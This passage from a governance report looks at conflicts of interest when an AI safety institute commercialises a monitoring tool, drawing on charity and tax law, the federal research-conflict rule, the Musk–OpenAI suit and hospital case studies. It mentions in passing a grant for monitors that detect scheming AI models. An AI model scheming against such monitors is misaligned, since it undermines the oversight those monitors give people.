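| Federal health agencies | Suspend or end research grants | None, unless it takes their money | The same, but staff's shares in their employer no longer count |
| The IRS | Tax insiders who gain from unfair deals; revoke the charity's exemption | Full, if it is a tax-exempt public charity | Little over a new company; some over a former charity for five years |
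| State attorneys general | Sue to protect charitable assets | Full | Covers what the charity still owns, and any conditions the company accepted |
| Donors | Withhold or reclaim money | Whatever the grant agreement provides | Lapses unless the agreement also binds the company |
| Shareholders | Sue directors over the company's stated purpose | None, because there are no shareholders | Begins, if it is a public benefit corporation |

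Tax and charity law mainly protect assets. If the institute sold its monitoring tool for a fair price and then published a lenient report on it, the insiders would owe no excess-benefit tax. An attorney general could act if the trustees had neglected their duties, but one lenient report would rarely prove that they had.

How much oversight lapses when a nonprofit becomes a company depends on the legal route. The federal tax on unfair insider deals also covers any organisation that was a charity within the five years before the deal, so a charity that turns itself into a company can't immediately start overpaying its founders without triggering the tax. In Apollo Research's case, a new company instead bought the nonprofit's intellectual property. The tax rules applied to that sale, but they do not cover what the new company later pays its founders, because it was never a charity. The fiscal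 sponsor also lost its everyday powers over the project, such as the power to refuse to sign a contract.

State supervision is also tied to the charity's assets. After a sale, the attorney general can ask what happened to the money but has no general power over how the buyer uses the technology. Much of California's power over OpenAI's company comes from the memorandum the state negotiated before the restructuring.

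### The federal rule on researchers' interests

The most detailed US rule on conflicts of interest in research applies only to work funded by the Public Health Service, a group of federal agencies that includes the National Institutes of Health. HHS's *Responsibility of Applicants for Promoting Objectivity in Research* (2011) contains the current version and the department's reasons for it. Researchers must report any shares they, their spouses or their dependent children own in a private company related to their work. For a listed company, they must report shares and recent pay that together exceed $5,000. The rule then sets deadlines:

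- Researchers report their interests when they apply for funding, update them every year, and report a new interest within 30 days.
- The institution has 60 days to review a new interest and, if it is a conflict, put a management plan in place.
- If someone fails to report a conflict or breaks a plan, the institution has 120 days to examine whether the research done in the meantime was biased. If it was, the institution must tell the funding agency what harm the bias did and how it will repair it.

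This rule does not cover an AI safety institute funded by donations and developers' fees. Even if an institute had a federal health grant, the rule would not cover shares held by the institute itself. HHS asked for comments on institutional conflicts in 2009 and 2010, but decided that requiring a policy without further guidance "would lead to confusion and inconsistencies across Institutions". It promised to keep considering the question, and closed the inspector general's recommendation in 2024 without acting on it.

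The rule also excludes shares in a researcher's own employer if the employer is a business. A tester at a nonprofit would have to report her shares in a monitoring company. If the nonprofit became that company and she continued the same federally funded tests, she would no longer have to report them, although her interest in the results would be at least as strong. Researchers also don't have to report royalties that a university shares with its inventors. The rule doesn't cover the first phase of federal small-business research grants, because HHS thought compliance would burden companies that average about 20 employees. A spinout's first federal grant may therefore be exempt.

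An agency can attach conditions to a grant, suspend it or end it. Some commenters wanted fines, dismissals or jail, but HHS declined to add them because it preferred to fit the response to each case. If a researcher with an unmanaged conflict has tested whether a treatment is safe or effective, the institution must require her to disclose the conflict in every public presentation of the results and to ask for corrections to earlier ones. One commenter pointed out that a journal could refuse the correction or print it where few people would notice.

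Enforcement also depends on how carefully the agency reads the reports. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *NIH Has Made Strides in Reviewing Financial Conflicts of Interest* (2019) counted 2,755 reported conflicts in fiscal year 2018, on 3 percent of NIH grants. Staff at the three NIH institutes it examined differed in how closely they read the reports, and nobody even occasionally checked the quality of their reviews. The 3 percent figure could mean that conflicts are uncommon or that institutions miss many of them.

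The rule is most useful to an AI safety institute as a model for grant agreements. A donor could copy its deadlines and its duty to re-examine research after a missed disclosure, and add the institute's own shares and contracts to the list of interests.

### What donors can enforce

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows why a donor needs written terms. Musk said he had given $38 million on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. In January 2026 the judge called the evidence for this unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. She also ruled that giving through an intermediary did not prevent Musk from suing. This should reassure AI safety donors who give through a fund or a fiscal sponsor, though another court could decide differently.

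Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and send $150 billion in damages to a charitable trust, as Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports. The jury's finding that he had sued too late was only advisory, but the judge accepted it. She said there was so much evidence for it that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot", according to the German broadcaster DW.

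NTD's *Jury Rules Against Elon Musk in His Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that OpenAI had also argued that Musk could not sue under California law because he was no longer a member, director or officer. A donor can avoid much of this argument by writing an enforcement right into the grant agreement. The agreement should also require prompt written notice of any plan to convert or to sell the funded work, so that the donor learns of a breach while there is still time to sue.

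Smaller organisations face the same issue when they convert. Luthien says it contacted all of its nonprofit's supporters about the grant money it still held. That was considerate, but a donor who first hears of a conversion after the decision can insist only on terms already in the grant agreement.

Apollo's work on monitoring shows what such terms might cover. The AI Safety Fund gave Apollo a grant to build "black box scheming monitors", according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and Apollo now offers a commercial monitoring tool. The announcement doesn't include the grant's terms, and there is no public evidence that the tool uses work the grant paid for. If it does, the fund might be content, since it wanted such monitors to exist. But a donor who wants the results to be free for everyone, or wants a company to pay for them, should say so before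 sending the money.

### Whether policies change behaviour

A policy can be strictly written but have no effect on what people do, or it can change what they do without making research less biased. Most studies have measured only the written policy.

Fabbri and colleagues found 20 studies that estimated what share of medical schools, teaching hospitals or their ethics boards had conflict of interest policies. The estimates ranged from 5 to 100 percent, with a median of 85 percent. They are higher than those in the surveys of institutional policies because these policies mostly concerned individuals. Nine studies scored the strength of medical schools' policies. The average scores ranged from 2 to 73 percent of the maximum, with a median of 30 percent, so the policies were often weak. Many also lacked any provision for oversight or penalties.

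Some of the rules had gaps. In a study of ethics boards at US medical schools, 75 percent of the policies barred members from discussing or voting on research in which they had a conflict, but only 14 percent barred them from serving as the reviewer. A member who could not vote could therefore still write the assessment that the others relied on.

The newest evidence suggests that policies at leading medical schools have stopped improving. *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies* (Bhat, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) compares the policy scores of 30 highly ranked schools in 2023 with their scores from 2014. Scores fell at 14 schools, rose at 11 and stayed the same at five. The average fell from 32.7 to 31.7 out of 42, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 11 schools sent in their policies, and the researchers took the rest from public sources, so they may have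 missed some internal rules.

Of the 30 schools, 29 earned the top score for their written enforcement provisions. Yet at every school, at least one of the 13 leaders whom the researchers checked had taken money from industry in 2023. These included 20 of 120 deans and 52 of 270 directors of students' clinical training. Of these 72 people, 32 had received more than $5,000. A school can therefore earn the top score for enforcement even when its leaders take industry money. The payments did not necessarily break any rules, because most of the policies allow consulting under some conditions.

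Publicity may strengthen policies more than the passage of time does. The American Medical Student Association began publishing annual rankings of medical schools in 2007, and Fabbri and colleagues say that the press coverage influenced several schools. In one US study they reviewed, the average score rose from 27 percent in 2008 to 56 percent in 2011. The association published its last ranking in 2014, and Bhat and colleagues found no improvement after that. Other pressures on schools also changed over those years, so the timing is only weak evidence that the rankings helped. Someone could publish a similar ranking of AI evaluators, but it would have to measure different things, because the medical scorecards deal mainly with gifts, meals and payments to individuals and mostly ignore institutions' own interests and sponsors' influence on studies.

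Some evidence suggests that policies change what doctors do. Fabbri and colleagues cite two studies in which limits on drug companies' marketing were associated with fewer prescriptions for new or heavily promoted psychiatric drugs. A ban on sales visits removes a specific influence on prescriptions, which researchers can count. Bias in research is much harder to measure, and none of the reviewed studies had tried to do so. An institute should therefore not offer a well-written policy as proof that its reports are impartial.

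### The outside review at Memorial Sloan Kettering

Memorial Sloan Kettering already had many of the right rules when its leaders' outside interests became a scandal in 2018. The hospital hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which interviewed 36 current and former employees and board members and examined 25,000 documents. In 2019 Mark Goodman, a partner at the firm, told staff that it had found "a number of instances of serious noncompliance" with the hospital's policies. ProPublica's *Memorial Sloan Kettering leaders violated conflict of interest rules* describes his presentation, based on a recording.

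The worst gap concerned the most senior people. Until 2014, executives had to take their outside interests to the hospital's conflict of interest committee. The hospital dropped this requirement because the committee reported to those same executives. Goodman thought the reason was sensible, but the general counsel's office, which took over the job, set up no formal procedure. "As a result," he said, "conflicts were allowed to persist without formal firewalls in place."

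Other rules were not fully carried out. Hospital policy required management plans for executives' conflicts, but officials did not put some plans into effect, either because they thought them unnecessary or because they did not realise they were needed. The policy also called for a board committee on conflicts, which the hospital had never created. Some researchers did not know that senior executives had financial stakes in the outcome of their studies.

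Goodman said the review found no intentional misconduct and no sign that the lapses had hurt patients or compromised research. He also objected to calling the lapses "violations". The hospital declined to release the findings, so outsiders cannot see how the firm looked for bias or which studies it checked. Interviews and documents are good evidence of whether a committee met, but much weaker evidence of whether a scientist interpreted data too generously.

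The hospital then created the missing committee, promised regular audits and agreed to publish its researchers' financial interests on its website. A student scorecard would probably have given the hospital credit for its old policy, because the hospital's failures were in carrying it out. An auditor should therefore ask for dated proof of each step, such as minutes showing when a recused executive left the room.

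### A yearly check and what should reopen the arrangement

The hypothetical institute could hire an outside reviewer to check these arrangements every year. Trustees with no stake in the company would appoint the reviewer for a fixed term and pay the fee in advance. The reviewer would see the conflict register, the contracts with the company and its list of shareholders, and would publish a short report. The check has to cover the director, who should have no say in the reviewer's appointment or pay.

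The table lists five events that should prompt a review of the arrangement before the next yearly check, along with the evidence an outsider could request and the remedies.

| Event | Evidence to ask for | First remedy | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company raises money | Shareholders before and after; new board seats and special rights | Recalculate the stake; give tests of any new investor's models to someone else | Sell the shares, or stop testing that investor's models |
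| Someone takes a post on both sides | Both job descriptions; pay and shares from each | Remove that person from decisions that affect both | The person resigns from one post |
| A new law creates demand for the product | The institute's advice to lawmakers; the company's sales forecasts | Disclose the stake in all such advice | Sell the shares, or stop advising on the law |
| The institute holds back a negative finding | A dated log of tests; the reason for each delay and who approved it | An outside reviewer sets a publication date and checks other reports from that period | End evaluations of the company's products and customers |
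| The stake passes its limit | Number of shares, latest price and the institute's budget | Sell down to the limit at the next opportunity | Give the excess to an independent grantmaker, or end the affected evaluations |

The federal health rule allows 60 days to review a new interest, which would be too slow here because the affected test could be over by then. The institute should reassign the affected work on the day the interest arises, and the reviewer should decide within a month whether to return it.

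A funding round can create a conflict even as it dilutes the institute's stake. If a developer whose models the institute tests buys 10 percent of the monitoring company, the institute and the developer become shareholders in the same business. The share price would not show this, so the reviewer needs the names of the new investors.

New laws are the hardest event to judge, because a safety institute may support a law for good reasons and also profit from it. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage founded a nonprofit, AVERI, to argue that outside auditors should examine the most advanced AI models. If lawmakers agree, companies that evaluate models will gain customers. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) describes one team that builds monitoring products and another that works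 on policy, including how developers use AI internally. A rule requiring developers to monitor their internal systems could help Apollo sell software, so lawmakers should learn about the product when they receive Apollo's advice.

Outsiders can't ask for a negative finding if they don't know it exists. The institute should log every test before the test begins and give the reviewer a copy of the log. If it logged 24 tests in a year and published 20 reports, the reviewer would read the other four results and publish the reason for each delay, such as a security flaw that a developer is still fixing. Staff could get around the log by never starting a test they expect to go badly, so the reviewer should also see the proposals the institute turned down.

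The trustees' $4 million limit on the stake is the easiest item for an outsider to check. If the institute publishes the number of shares and the latest price, anyone can calculate the stake's value.

In 2011 HHS estimated that a management plan takes 80 hours to develop and 12 hours a year to monitor. At that rate, the seven entries in the institute's register would take 560 hours initially, or about 14 weeks of one person's work, and then 84 hours a year. The estimate was for institutions with federal grants, and a small institute could probably use one plan for several entries. If the work still seems too much for one spinout, the institute can avoid most of it by taking cash for the tool.

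The institute also needs to give someone the power to insist on the check. A donor who gives $1 million in four instalments could hold back the last $250,000 until the reviewer's report is public. The payment should depend only on publication, not on the reviewer's conclusions, because donors have their own preferences about the results. The institute can use the tool's licence to require the company to supply records.

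Selling the shares is the right final remedy when ownership is the problem. A sale won't help much if the institute has withheld a result to please a developer that pays for tests, since the institute would still want that developer's next contract. In that case, the institute should stop evaluating the developer's models, even though testing brings in a quarter of its budget. Before stopping, it should hand its methods and unfinished tests to another evaluator, so that the developer does not escape scrutiny because of the institute's failure.
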